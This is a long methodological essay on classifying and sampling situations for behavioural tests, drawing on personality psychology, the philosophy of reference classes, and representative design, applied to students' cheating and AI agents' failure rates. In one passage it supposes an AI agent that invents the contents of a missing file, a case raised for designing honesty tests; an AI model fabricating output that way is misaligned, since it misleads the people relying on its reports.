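Unlike correlation, distance takes into account how strong the qualities are. Correlation groups the quiz with the exam, which has the same pattern at much higher intensity, while distance groups the quiz with the lunch because both are mild. A tester who wants to know what kinds of things students do in a situation might prefer correlation. For cheating, intensity probably matters most, and a tester who relied on correlation would ignore it and use weekly quizzes to predict behaviour in finals.

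This conflict cannot arise with the RSQ. Every rater puts the same number of items in each of the nine piles, so all situations have the same average score and the same spread, and the squared distance between two situations always equals 624 × (1 − r), where r is their correlation. But because the piles are fixed, the RSQ can't show that the exam involves more duty than the quiz, only that duty is among the most characteristic features of both.

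Raw similarity scores also need a baseline. In Sherman and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two situations was 0.20 in the students' own ratings and 0.45 in outsiders' ratings. A correlation of 0.45 between two situations rated by outsiders would therefore indicate only average similarity.

### Do similar situations bring similar behaviour?

Sherman and colleagues used these scores to test the common assumption that people behave more alike in situations that are more alike, which earlier studies had often failed to show. After a first visit for personality questionnaires, 202 undergraduates came to the laboratory four times over several weeks. Each time, the student wrote on a card what he or she had been doing at a set hour the day before, sorted the RSQ statements to describe the situation, and sorted 67 statements to describe his or her own behaviour in it. Later, four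 research assistants read each card and sorted the RSQ statements themselves.

Each student's four situations form six pairs. For each pair, the researchers correlated the two descriptions of the situation and, separately, the two descriptions of behaviour. The behaviour correlations averaged 0.41 within a person, against 0.23 for all pairs of reports in the study. Each student's situations were also more alike than situations in general, with correlations averaging 0.33 against 0.20 in the students' own ratings and 0.52 against 0.45 in the assistants'. Some of the consistency in people's daily behaviour may therefore come from their ending up in similar situations.

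Students whose four situations were more alike also behaved more consistently across them, with a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.74). This is very high for psychology, and it may be inflated because the same student described both the situation and the behaviour, one straight after the other. A student who sorts the cards in much the same way whatever happened will appear to have had similar situations and to have behaved consistently in them.

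Two other results help to judge how much of the 0.66 is real. The researchers tested, for each student separately, whether behaviour was more similar in pairs of situations that were more alike. The correlation averaged 0.63 and was positive for about 87% of students. A fixed sorting habit would not produce this pattern, although a bad mood on the day of sorting could affect both descriptions. The individual correlations are also very noisy because each is based on only six pairs, and one student's was −0.88.

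The other result uses the assistants' ratings of the situations, so the descriptions of situation and behaviour come from different sources. The correlation then falls from 0.66 to 0.33, and the variation explained falls from 44% to 11%. But 0.33 may be too low, because the assistants had very little information about the situations. One card read, in full, "I was watching TV". The true correlation probably lies between the two figures, and even the lower one is good evidence that the RSQ measures something related to behaviour.

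Once the researchers took the students' own ratings into account, the assistants' ratings added almost nothing to the prediction. This may be because situations affect people through how people interpret them, or because the behaviour reports also came from the students rather than the assistants. This study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Personality made a small further difference. Among students whose situations were equally similar, those who described themselves as cheerful, dependable or ethically consistent reported more consistent behaviour, with correlations of about 0.2 or less. *Personality Consistency and Situational Influences on Behavior* used repeated surveys of people at work and found that those whose personality showed itself more consistently were also more consistently helpful. The perceived consistency of their situations accounted for part of this link.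 That study also relied on participants to report their own situations and behaviour.

### Tests in other countries

A classification might work only in the population it was developed in. Moon and Ahn (문 and 안, 2024), in *한국인의 상황 특성 인식에 기반한 상황 분류 모델*, tested DIAMONDS on 431 employed South Koreans aged 25 to 39. They thought Mating might merge with Negativity or Adversity, because many young Koreans had come to see dating and marriage as a burden. About half rated a situation they had been in the day before, and the rest rated a short written scene designed to illustrate one of the eight dimensions. A confirmatory factor analysis supported the eight dimensions, with the same structure in both groups.

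The recalled situations are better evidence than the scenes, because the scenes had been written to fit the classification. Even in the recalled situations, some pairs of dimensions had correlations as high as 0.71. A tester would rarely find one dimension of such a pair without the other, though the two may be distinct in principle.

In *Integration of the DIAMONDS and CAPTION situation taxonomies*, 363 South Koreans in the same age range rated situations on both questionnaires. Their ratings again formed seven domains, but some were made up of different dimensions from those in Western studies. The researchers then compared solutions with one factor, two factors and so on, to see how broad factors divide into narrower ones. The three-factor solution matched earlier work, with one factor for negative situations, one for positive situations and one for tasks. The broad factors therefore seem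 to hold across cultures more reliably than the narrower ones.

The largest cross-cultural test is *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad* by Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues, which uses International Situations Project data from 15,221 people, mostly students, in 61 countries and one further region. Each person described one situation from the previous day, rated it on seven of the DIAMONDS dimensions and reported what they did in it. The expected links between situations and behaviour were sizeable and held in most places. Theories of culture were less well supported. They predicted that situations would influence behaviour more in collectivist countries, where social roles count for more, but situations had less influence there.

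This shows that the dimensions are useful in many countries, but not that people there would have come up with them, since the questionnaires were mostly Western. Research that starts with local words, as the Hebrew study did, is better for testing that. Some of the links also depend on how the items were worded. Kuper and colleagues expected situations high in duty to go with what they call agency, but one of their agency items was about working at a hard task, which people will report almost by definition when a job has to be done. Each person reported only one situation, so the project can't show whether anyone behaves consistently.

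### Ratings by language model

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *The Structure of Social Situations*, Bhatia, Yang and Cohen (2026) used generative AI to code more than 20,000 descriptions of interactions between two people. The descriptions came from sources including short stories by online participants, blogs, novels and reading-comprehension exams (Carnegie Mellon University, *Research Uses AI to Examine Social Exchanges and Interactions*). The models recorded who was involved, what they were doing, where and why, as well as qualities such as conflict, power and duty. The researchers used these records to derive dozens of types of interaction. They found the same kinds of links between cues and characteristics as earlier studies, in far more situations than human raters could have covered.

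The agreement with earlier studies is encouraging but weaker than it appears from the numbers. If a model reads that one character is the other's boss, it may rate the interaction high on power even if nobody in the story uses any, because bosses and power go together in the text it learned from. The cue and the characteristic would then come from the same source, as they do when a student rates both the situation and the behaviour. Human ratings of a few hundred randomly chosen descriptions would show how serious this problem is.

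The collection also can't supply the weights for an overall rate, because people write stories about things worth telling, such as the pet mishaps that form one category in the university's list. The researchers note that short stories probably leave out more complex situations, that the models have biases, and that all the texts were in English.

### Signs that a classification has failed

If raters who read about the same situation agree no better than raters who read about different ones, the scores reflect differences between raters, not situations. The RSQ passes this test. In the 2010 study, assistants' ratings of the same situation correlated at 0.49 on average, against 0.23 for two situations paired at random, though the researchers had replaced one rating for about 50 situations where agreement was poor. A classification also fails if the same dimensions don't reappear when new people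 rate new situations. Finding the same number of factors in a second analysis is not enough, because those factors can group the statements differently.

A classification can pass both tests and still be useless for the behaviour in question. A tester can check for this by taking situations with nearly the same scores and looking for another feature that predicts differences in the behaviour. Suppose 200 unsupervised tests have almost identical DIAMONDS profiles, and students copy in 40 of the 100 held in the last week of term but in only 10 of the 100 held earlier. The classification puts all 200 tests in one type, even though copying is four times as common in the last week. The tester should then check the difference in new situations, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing 200 tests will find one that appears to predict copying by chance.

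A classification of situations that fails to predict one behaviour may still predict others. Sherman describes a study by Charles Lord (1982) in which ratings of how similar situations were did not predict whether people were consistently conscientious. Shoda, Mischel and Wright (1993) later had some success by comparing the abilities that situations required. Someone who wants to test honesty therefore cannot rely on evidence that DIAMONDS predicts enthusiasm or hard work. The obvious dimension for testing honesty is Deception, but Kuper and colleagues had to leave it out because only one item in their data came close to it, and that item was about hostility.

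## Choosing how finely to divide situations

In the example of 200 unsupervised tests, students copied in 25% of all the tests but in 40% of those held in the last week of term. Suppose another unsupervised test takes place next Friday, when term ends. A tester who classes it as an "unsupervised test" will estimate a 25% chance of copying, while one who classes it as an "unsupervised test in the last week of term" will estimate 40%. Both have counted correctly, and Friday's test belongs to both types. It also belongs to any number of other types, such as maths tests, tests after lunch and tests in rooms with a window, each with its own rate of copying.

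The *grain* of a classification is how finely it divides situations into types. If a tester knew the exact share and failure rate of every type, weighting each failure rate by its share would give the same overall rate at any grain. In practice the grain makes a large difference, because testers have to estimate these numbers from limited tests and people often want a prediction for one kind of situation or even one occasion. Philosophers have run into the problem of choosing a grain in both the theory of probability and the theory of knowledge.

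### The reference class problem

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, considers the probability that a man called John Smith will still be alive in ten years. Smith is a human, an American, an American male, a 42-year-old American male, and a steeplejack with advanced lung cancer. The survival rate presumably differs between these groups. The group whose rate is used as Smith's probability is called the *reference class*, and choosing that group is the *reference class problem*.

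The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Salmon points out that narrowness and reliability can conflict. Narrowing the class to 42-year-old steeplejacks with lung cancer makes its members more like Smith, but there may be too few of them to give reliable statistics. Reichenbach knew this, and held that probability, strictly speaking, applies only to sequences of events and that practical needs often decide which class to use for a single event. A tester can choose a class this way, but two testers with the same data would have no reason to choose the same one.

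Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects the other informative accounts of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point against treating individual probabilities as degrees of belief. A doctor who calls her 30% a degree of belief still has to decide which patients' records should guide it. Hájek's remedy is to treat probability as fundamentally conditional, for example 25% given an unsupervised test and 40% given an unsupervised test in the last week of term. The two figures then no longer conflict, but a school deciding whether to put a teacher in the room on Friday still has to choose which one to use.

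### The generality problem

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who knows trees well, looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happened only once, and only a type of process can be reliable. Her process belongs to endlessly many types. She formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and she recognised a maple from its leaves, which is more so. She also identified the species of a tree behind a solid object, in this case a window pane, and that type of process is usually unreliable. Reliabilism can't be used to judge whether her belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

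Conee and Feldman set conditions for a solution that also suit behavioural tests. The solution must give a general rule for choosing the type. Otherwise a reliabilist is like someone who claims that races are won by "the suitable type" of horse and works out what was suitable after seeing which horse won. The rule must also give plausible results, without building the answer into the types. A theory with only two types of process, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would get the cases right, but its verdicts would depend entirely on the quality of the evidence. A tester makes a similar mistake by sorting tests into tempting and not tempting according to whether Mia copied.

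Conee and Feldman argue that everyday types of belief-forming process are too broad. A hasty glance can tell you that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Even a narrower type, such as identifying the species of a close, unobstructed object in bright sunlight, groups sober observers with drunk ones. Scientific types don't identify a single right type either, because the same act of seeing is an electrochemical, an organic and a visual process. Conee and Feldman call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

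Juan Comesaña tried to solve the generality problem by proposing that whatever a belief is based on should fix the type, but Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, argues that this leaves the problem unsolved and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. Michael Bishop argued that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem, so it is no special reason to reject reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes that. The topic summary on PhilArchive leaves open whether any of the published responses is satisfactory.

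Testers have an easier task than reliabilists, who need the type that settles whether a belief is justified, however the answer will be used. A tester needs types that help to forecast one kind of behaviour, and may use different types to forecast another.

### Salmon's test

Salmon's rule for reference classes provides a test for this purpose. Let A be a type of situation, B the behaviour and C some further feature. C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if

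P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A feature is relevant to a behaviour if the behaviour has a different probability in A-situations that have the feature than in A-situations generally. A type is *homogeneous* for the behaviour if no feature is relevant within it. Salmon advises using the broadest homogeneous class, which means splitting a type whenever a relevant feature is available and never splitting it on an irrelevant one. John Smith's health is relevant to his survival, but his eye colour and licence plate number presumably are not. Splitting by eye colour would leave fewer people in each group from whom to estimate the same survival rate.

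Salmon adds a restriction, taken from the mathematician Richard von Mises, that we must be able to tell whether a case has the feature without using the outcome. If the question is how often red balls are drawn from an urn, we may pick out every third draw, but not every draw of a red ball. The restriction also rules out sorting Mia's tests by whether she copied.

A tester can use the same idea to decide when to merge types. In a discussion of Salmon's work, Cosma Shalizi treats combinations of features as equivalent when they give the outcome the same probability, and groups equivalent combinations into one cell. A broken search tool and a missing file could then belong to the same type if an AI agent fails equally often with both. They would be equivalent only for a test of how often the agent fails. The agent might give up when the search tool breaks but invent the contents of the missing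 file, so a test of honesty would have to treat them as separate types.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives an AI agent 400 office tasks and it fails 20 of them, or 5%. One of the agent's tools broke during 40 of the tasks.

| | Trials | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool broke | 40 | 16 | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| No tool broke | 360 | 4 | 1.1% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
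| All trials | 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

If breakages made no difference, we would expect about 2 failures among the 40 trials with a broken tool. There were 16, so the feature is almost certainly relevant, and under Salmon's rule we should split.

Tools broke in 10% of the trials. If they break in only 2% of real use, the forecast becomes 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1.1%, or about 1.9%. The unsplit figure of 5% was more than two and a half times too high, and the interval around it doesn't even include 1.9%. With two types, the error from failing to split is

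(share in the test − share in use) × (rate in one type − rate in the other)

which here is 0.08 × 38.9 points, or about 3.1 points. If either bracket is zero, so is the error. Had tools broken in 10% of real use as well, the forecast would have been 5% with or without the split. A relevant split therefore improves an overall forecast only if the test and real use contain the two types in different proportions. Anyone who wants to know what happens when a tool breaks needs the split in any case.

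### What splitting costs

The intervals in the table are *Wilson intervals*, a standard way to show which true rates are reasonably compatible with a count. For an observed rate p in n trials, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The interval is wider when there are fewer trials. Suppose the tester then divides the 40 breakages by which of four tools broke, and finds 4 failures in 10 for each. The rate is still 40%, but the interval for each tool now runs from 17% to 69%. The tester has learned nothing from the split and is much less certain about every type. Salmon's ban on irrelevant splits is meant to prevent this waste of evidence.

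With little data, even a relevant split can make an estimate worse. If a tool's true rate is near 40%, an estimate from its 10 trials typically misses by about 15 points. An estimate from all 40 trials typically misses the average rate for the four tools by about 8 points, and any difference between that average and the tool's true rate adds to the error. A separate estimate for one tool is therefore more accurate on average only if that tool's true rate differs from the average by more than about 13 points. Under Salmon's rule, any difference at all justifies a split. That is right for someone who already knows the rates, but a tester who has to estimate them should tolerate some differences, and so faces Reichenbach's trade-off again.

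The overall forecast weights each type's rate by its share of use, so it ranges only from 1.6% to 2.2% across the wide interval for broken tools, but from 1.2% to 3.6% across the narrow interval for working tools. A tester who can afford another 100 trials and cares only about the overall rate should run most of them on tasks where the tools work.

### Why nobody can show that no relevant split remains

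Suppose the tester divides the 360 trials without a breakage into long and short tasks and finds 2 failures in 180 for each. Task length could still matter, because the Wilson interval for 2 in 180 is about 0.3% to 4%, and true rates of 0.5% and 2% could easily have produced this result. More trials would narrow the range of possible differences but never reduce it to zero.

Trials can also be divided by features other than length. There are about 10¹²⁰ ways to divide 400 trials into two groups, and nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) makes the general point that, with finite data and computation, nobody can verify a requirement that covers every possible division of the data. Trying many splits also quickly increases the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features, none of which matters, there is about a 64%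 chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance.

There is also a logical difficulty. *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* (1986) notes that, formally, a relevant split always exists unless the probability is exactly 0 or 1. Someone can always list the trial numbers of all the failures. Salmon's restriction is supposed to exclude such lists, but it is hard to state exactly which features it allows. The difficulty also threatens James Beebe's proposed solution to the generality problem (2004), which uses Salmon's test to choose the type of process. If every formally possible split counted, the splitting would end only with types that always or never lead to true beliefs, and a belief would be justified exactly when it was true.

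Salmon names two weaker claims that a tester can honestly make. A type is *epistemically homogeneous* if we know or suspect that a relevant split exists but don't know what it is. It is *practically homogeneous* if we know which feature matters but finding out which cases have it is too much trouble, as with the exact forces on a tossed coin. In *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, Salmon insists that true homogeneity means more than either. The weaker claims are enough for a test report if the tester lists the features checked and states how large a difference the trials could have missed.

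*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when someone predicts many cases at once, although they cannot solve it for one individual. These tools are therefore more useful to someone testing an AI system than to a psychologist who has to judge one child.

### Doris's narrow traits

How finely a tester divides situations also affects what they can say about an agent's traits. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, Doris (1998) rejects broad traits such as courage and allows only local ones, which he thinks may be extremely fine-grained. One of his later examples is courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. Someone with this trait could still behave like a coward when sailing in the same weather with new acquaintances. On this view, a personality is *fragmented*, made up of many local traits, some admirable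 and some not.

Doris illustrates how fine the divisions might be with an experiment by Isen and Levin (1972), in which a woman dropped a folder of papers near people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had found a coin in the phone's return slot, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Doris suggests that a person might be reliably helpful after finding a coin and reliably unhelpful otherwise. The experiment can't show this, because a local trait requires the same person to behave alike on repeated occasions, and each caller was observed only once. Even the difference between the two groups is doubtful, since Webber (2006), in *Virtue, Character and Situation*, reports that repetitions of the experiment have had wildly differing results.

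Doris anticipates the complaint that a personality made of countless fragments would be useless for prediction. He replies that we could learn a good deal about how someone will behave from a "suitably fine-grained" inventory of their local traits. This is true, but it leaves open how fine the grain should be. A reviewer of Doris's 2002 book *Lack of Character* points out that he doesn't specify how local a local trait is. If Henry is honest at work but not at home, he may be honest at work only about money, and that trait could be divided again. Salmon's test could supply the missing rule, which is to divide Henry's honesty further only where his behaviour differs.

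### Webber's objection

Webber argues that Doris arrives at fragmented traits by treating a trait as a link between a stimulus and a response, which Webber calls crude behaviourism. On the older view that Webber finds in Aristotle, a trait is a lasting disposition to feel an inclination of a certain strength in response to a certain feature of a situation. A situation can arouse several inclinations at once, and the strongest determines what a person does. Someone who hurries past a stranger in distress may care about others as much as ever, but care more about being on time.

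The practical advantage is prediction. If we know how strongly a person responds to distress and to lateness, we can predict how they will respond to both together, even if we have never seen that combination. On the fragmented view, the response to the combination depends on a new and unknown local trait. Ten features that are each either present or absent give 1,024 combinations to observe. If each feature has a fixed effect and the effects add up, we can predict the response to every combination from eleven numbers, one for each feature and one for the starting level.

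As evidence, Webber cites experiments on a "culture of honour" in the American South. White male students walked down a corridor, where a man working for the experimenters bumped and insulted some of them. In one version, the students then finished a story about a man whose friend makes passes at his fiancée. Among southerners, 75% of those who had been insulted ended it with violence or a threat, compared with 20% of those who had not. In another version, testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners and 4% in other southerners. In a third, the students met a very large man coming the other way, and insulted southerners gave way at about three feet, other southerners at about nine. Insults had little effect on northerners in any version. Webber explains all these results with one disposition, a strong inclination to respond violently to insults, whereas on the stimulus-and-response view,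 story endings and corridor behaviour have to count as separate traits.

These results favour explanations that reach across situations, but they come from comparing groups. A claim about an individual's trait needs evidence that the man who wrote a violent ending would also have stood his ground in the corridor, which these results don't provide. Webber's account can also become too flexible. None of the insulted students attacked anyone, which Webber attributes to other inclinations at work in the experiment. Unless researchers measure the strength of each inclination beforehand, some mixture of them will fit any behaviour.

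Webber makes the testable claim that a trait produces an inclination of about the same strength whenever the relevant feature is present. A tester can check the equivalent claim about an AI agent. Suppose that marking a request as urgent raises the agent's failure rate from 1% to 3% when all its tools work, which roughly triples the odds of failure. If urgency has the same effect on the odds when a tool has broken, the failure rate should rise from 40% to about 67%. A rate close to 67% in new trials would support broad, additive effects. A rate that stayed at 40% would mean that urgency matters only when the tools work, and that the tester needs a separate situation type for urgent requests with a broken tool.

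### When a trait claim becomes too narrow to be wrong

Mia copied in four of her ten tests. Suppose the tester records whether each test was in maths, after lunch, on a wet day and in the last week of term. These four features give 16 possible types, so each of the ten tests could be the only one of its type. The tester could then report that Mia always copies in maths tests on wet afternoons before the last week, never copies in history tests on dry mornings, and so on through all ten. These types are not defined by their outcomes, and an observer could record the features in advance, but each claim fits the record only because it rests on a single test.

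Finer types make claims safer in this way only until someone tests the claims again. If Mia sits another maths test on a wet afternoon and does not copy, the claim that she always copies in that type of situation is false. But a very narrow type may never come up again. Twenty yes-or-no features give just over a million types, and 400 trials can cover at most 0.04% of them. If all the types were equally common, the next situation would almost certainly be of a type the tester had never seen, and the tester could not use the record to predict behaviour in it.

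Doris's standards rule out the emptiest claims about traits. His chapter *Character and Consistency* requires a trait to make the relevant behaviour markedly more likely than chance, and good evidence for a trait includes behaviour that differs from what most people do in that situation. Local traits must also show up repeatedly. Courage when sailing in rough weather with friends meets these standards if the person sails often enough for someone to check and behaves better than most sailors would, but courage when sailing with these friends in last Tuesday's storm does not, because that storm happened only once.

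A tester can decide how finely to divide situations by choosing types on half of the data and scoring their predictions on the other half. Scoring types on the trials used to choose them always favours the finest division. In the example of the AI agent, predicting a 5% chance of failure for each of the 400 trials gives an average squared error of 0.048. Splitting the trials by whether a tool broke reduces the error to 0.034, and giving every trial its own type reduces it to zero. On new trials, the split by broken tools should keep most of its advantage, while the 400 single-trial types provide no predictions.

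## Drawing a sample of situations

After choosing the types of situation, a tester picks the particular situations for the test. Psychologists learn to sample people carefully, because even a well-run study of students may not apply to pensioners. Brunswik complained in the 1940s that they failed to apply the same logic to situations. A researcher who tests 200 people on two tasks has a sample of 200 for generalising to other people, but a sample of only two for generalising to other tasks.

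The habit has lasted. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, checked 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all stressed that participants should be representative, but only seven mentioned that the test material should be too. Psychologists rarely sample people at random either, though they know that they should.

### Representative and systematic design

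Brunswik's alternative was *representative design*, in which the researcher defines the environment that the conclusion should cover and draws situations from it, preferably at random. He argues that ordinary sampling statistics then allow researchers to generalise from people's success in the sample to their success in the whole environment (passage reproduced in Brunswik Society, 2022). Such a sample includes situations in which people's usual methods fail badly, but only about as often as they occur in the environment.

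He contrasted this with *systematic design*, in which the experimenter varies one or a few features and holds the rest constant. Holding one feature constant can make others vary together. If every object in an experiment on judging size is equally far away, the larger object always makes the larger image on the eye, so the experimenter can't tell whether the person is responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. Experimenters can avoid this by testing every combination of features equally often (a factorial design), but this separates features that usually occur together in ordinary life. In a factorial test of honesty, half of the final exams would have no supervisor, although schools almost never leave a final exam unsupervised.

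Brunswik followed his own rule in a study published in 1944. For four weeks, an experimenter accompanied a graduate student in psychology through her daily routine and interrupted her at random intervals, on the street, on campus, in the laboratory and at home. In each of the 180 resulting situations, she estimated the size of an object in view, and the experimenter then measured it. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik as saying that the sample might not represent "life" perfectly but was more varied than any laboratory design could be. Because the study sampled only one person, it is evidence of how well this student judged sizes in her own surroundings, but very weak evidence about anyone else.

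### Control and cost

Experimenters replied that representative design gives up control. In real schools, unsupervised tests also tend to be less important, so a researcher who finds more cheating in them can't tell whether students cheated because no one was watching or because the test mattered less. Brunswik proposed separating the effects of such features statistically afterwards, which works only if the features sometimes occur separately. If schools always supervise final exams, data from real exams can't show what students would do in an unsupervised final.

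The other complaint was that representative design took too much work, and Brunswik largely agreed. He called it a "formidable task in practice" and thought it would ideally need huge group projects. Hogarth's *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) likewise describes it as a high methodological standard. Brunswik later switched to photographs of objects, and a critic pointed out that he had not sampled the photographs at random. Brunswik also conceded that he had never precisely defined the population of situations in the 1944 study, which is another instance of the reference class problem.

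Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, suggested an easier version, in which researchers invent cases whose features have the same range, frequency and correlations as in the real environment. They must first study that environment carefully. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people weigh information when they make judgements, many of them about professionals such as doctors and managers. Of the 74 studies that cited Brunswik or his followers, 42 used invented cases. Most of the researchers had studied the task first, for example by interviewing people with experience of it, but they were often vague or silent about how often features occurred and which ones went together. Only three of the 42 studies combined the features in a representative way. Another 33 used a factorial design, and none of those discarded the unrealistic combinations. The share of representative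 designs was slightly higher outside the tradition, at seven of the 56 studies that used invented cases.

The studies that used real cases came closer to Brunswik's ideal. Of the 32 such studies in his tradition, 12 sampled cases at random, seven sampled them in some other way, one used the whole population, and 12 did not report how they chose their cases.

Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that tested whether people judge representative cases differently from unrepresentative ones, and the results were mixed. In one study, livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. They appeared to use 9 to 11 features when they rated 64 invented pigs described on paper, and fewer than three when they rated photographs of real pigs. But there were only eight photographs, and no statistical analysis can identify the separate effects of nine features from eight pigs, so the experts may have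 used just as many features both times.

Systematic design is better for some purposes, such as distinguishing between strategies that usually predict the same choice. Rieskamp and Hoffrage (1999, described by Dhami and colleagues) wanted to know which of eight strategies people use to guess the most profitable of four companies. When the companies were drawn at random, the strategies predicted the same choice 92% of the time, and each matched between 79% and 83% of people's choices, so the researchers could not tell which one people were using. They then picked groups of companies on which the strategies disagreed. Each strategy matched between 33% and 66% of choices in these groups, which made the strategies much easier to distinguish, but the average match fell from 81% to 51%. The hand-picked groups alone would therefore have led researchers to badly underestimate how well the strategies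 predict choices between randomly drawn companies.

### The case of overconfidence

Research on confidence provides the best evidence that sampling can change a finding. In the standard experiment, people answer two-option general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are of each answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. *Overconfidence* is their average confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. In the classic results, when people said they were 100% sure, they were right about 80% of the time, and psychologists came to regard overconfidence as a stable human failing.

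Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that people seemed overconfident because of how the questions were chosen. They proposed that people who don't know an answer rely on clues. For example, when one large West German city had a football team in the top division and another did not, the city with the team was larger in 91% of cases. Someone who has learned this and says they are "91% sure" will be right 91% of the time on such pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If half of their questions of this kind are exceptions to the rule, the same person will be right only 50% of the time and will seem overconfident by 41 percentage points.

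To test the idea, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city had more inhabitants in each of the 300 possible pairs. They took another 50 questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students answered all 350 questions.

| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
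|---|---|---|---|
| 50 selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| 300 pairs of randomly drawn cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |

Warning students about overconfidence made no difference, and offering a prize for the best performance made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. When asked how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, students guessed about one too few on the selected set and about nine too few on each batch of city questions, as if they expected as many misleading questions as quizzes usually contain. A second experiment with 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities gave similar results. Overconfidence was 14.4 or 16.4 points on the selected questions and 3.7 or 1.8 points on the cities, depending on the answer scale.

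Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were easier. Psychologists already knew that people are more overconfident on harder questions, which is called the *hard-easy effect*. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to address this by picking 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones. The students were overconfident on those too, so the researchers concluded that selection was responsible, whatever the topic. But the result fits Griffin and Tversky's explanation equally well, because picking questions that many students got wrong also necessarily lowers the percentage correct.

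*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) combines results for 95 selected and 35 randomly sampled sets of questions. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but people got 64% of the selected questions right and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore about 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. To control for difficulty, the paper also compares hard sets matched on the percentage people got right, which averaged 65%. Overconfidence was 10 points in the 29 selected sets and 5 points in the 12 random ones. People were thus more overconfident on selected questions even at equal difficulty, but random sampling did not remove overconfidence on hard questions.

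Some of the remaining hard-easy effect may come from the way researchers measure it. On a scale that starts at 50%, people who are only guessing can't report too little confidence, so any careless use of the scale counts as overconfidence. Chance errors in the percentage correct also create a false link between difficulty and overconfidence, because both measures include that percentage. Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in data from their own laboratory, and the hard-easy effect shrank by about two thirds. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived mathematically that every type of judge will almost always show the effect. The effect is therefore poor evidence of a flaw in people's thinking.

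Juslin and colleagues were not neutral, since they had defended the sampling explanation for years, and 17 of the 35 random sets came from their laboratory. The studies they combined also differed in many other ways. Researchers drew the cities at random but chose the topic themselves. The theory of Gigerenzer and colleagues predicts good calibration only for topics that people know from daily life, so a defender can always dismiss a bad result by calling the topic unfamiliar. There is strong evidence that hand-picked questions exaggerated overconfidence, but much weaker evidence that people judge their own knowledge accurately in general.

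### Treating chosen items as the whole population

The 80 students gave 24,000 answers about pairs of cities, but the pairs were drawn from only 25 cities. If one of these cities was much larger than its fame suggests, it misled every student in up to 24 questions. Testing another 1,000 students on the same cities would not have corrected this. Drawing new cities, as the researchers did in their second experiment, gives some idea of how much the choice of cities matters.

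In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark accused language researchers of ignoring this kind of variation. Dhami and colleagues illustrate his point with experiments that time how quickly people confirm sentences such as "a daisy is a flower" and "a daisy is a plant". People's speed depends partly on how common the words are. If the narrower category happens to have the more common name in every example, the difference in speed between the two kinds of sentence will look highly reliable but may largely disappear with other words. Clark called this mistake the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers treat items as *fixed* when they analyse the data as if these were the only items of interest, and as *random* when they treat them as a sample from a larger population.

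Researchers can make the same mistake when the test material is people. Wells and Windschitl (1999) discuss experiments on whether men are more courteous to women than to other men. If only one actor plays the male role, participants may be reacting to something peculiar to him. Judd, Westfall and Kenny, in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), recommended statistical models that estimate both variation between participants and variation between items. Tal Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extended the criticism to everything else that researchers hold constant, such as the task, the instructions and the laboratory. No study can vary all of these, so Yarkoni wants psychologists to make narrower claims.

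Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, which is a problem for testers of AI systems who are tempted to run a few scenarios many times. The *within-scenario correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the runs are. It is 0 if knowing that one run failed does not help to predict another run of that scenario, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. Suppose a tester writes 40 scenarios, runs each of them 25 times and finds that the agent fails in 200 of the 1,000 runs, or 20%. If ρ is 0.5, an agent that has failed one run of a scenario has a 60% chance of failing the next run of it.

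For m scenarios with k runs each, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise estimate is

n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which here is 1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 13, or about 77. This is the *effective sample size*. A tester who believes that there are 1,000 independent trials will report a 95% interval of roughly 17.5% to 22.5%. With 77, it runs from about 11% to 29%.

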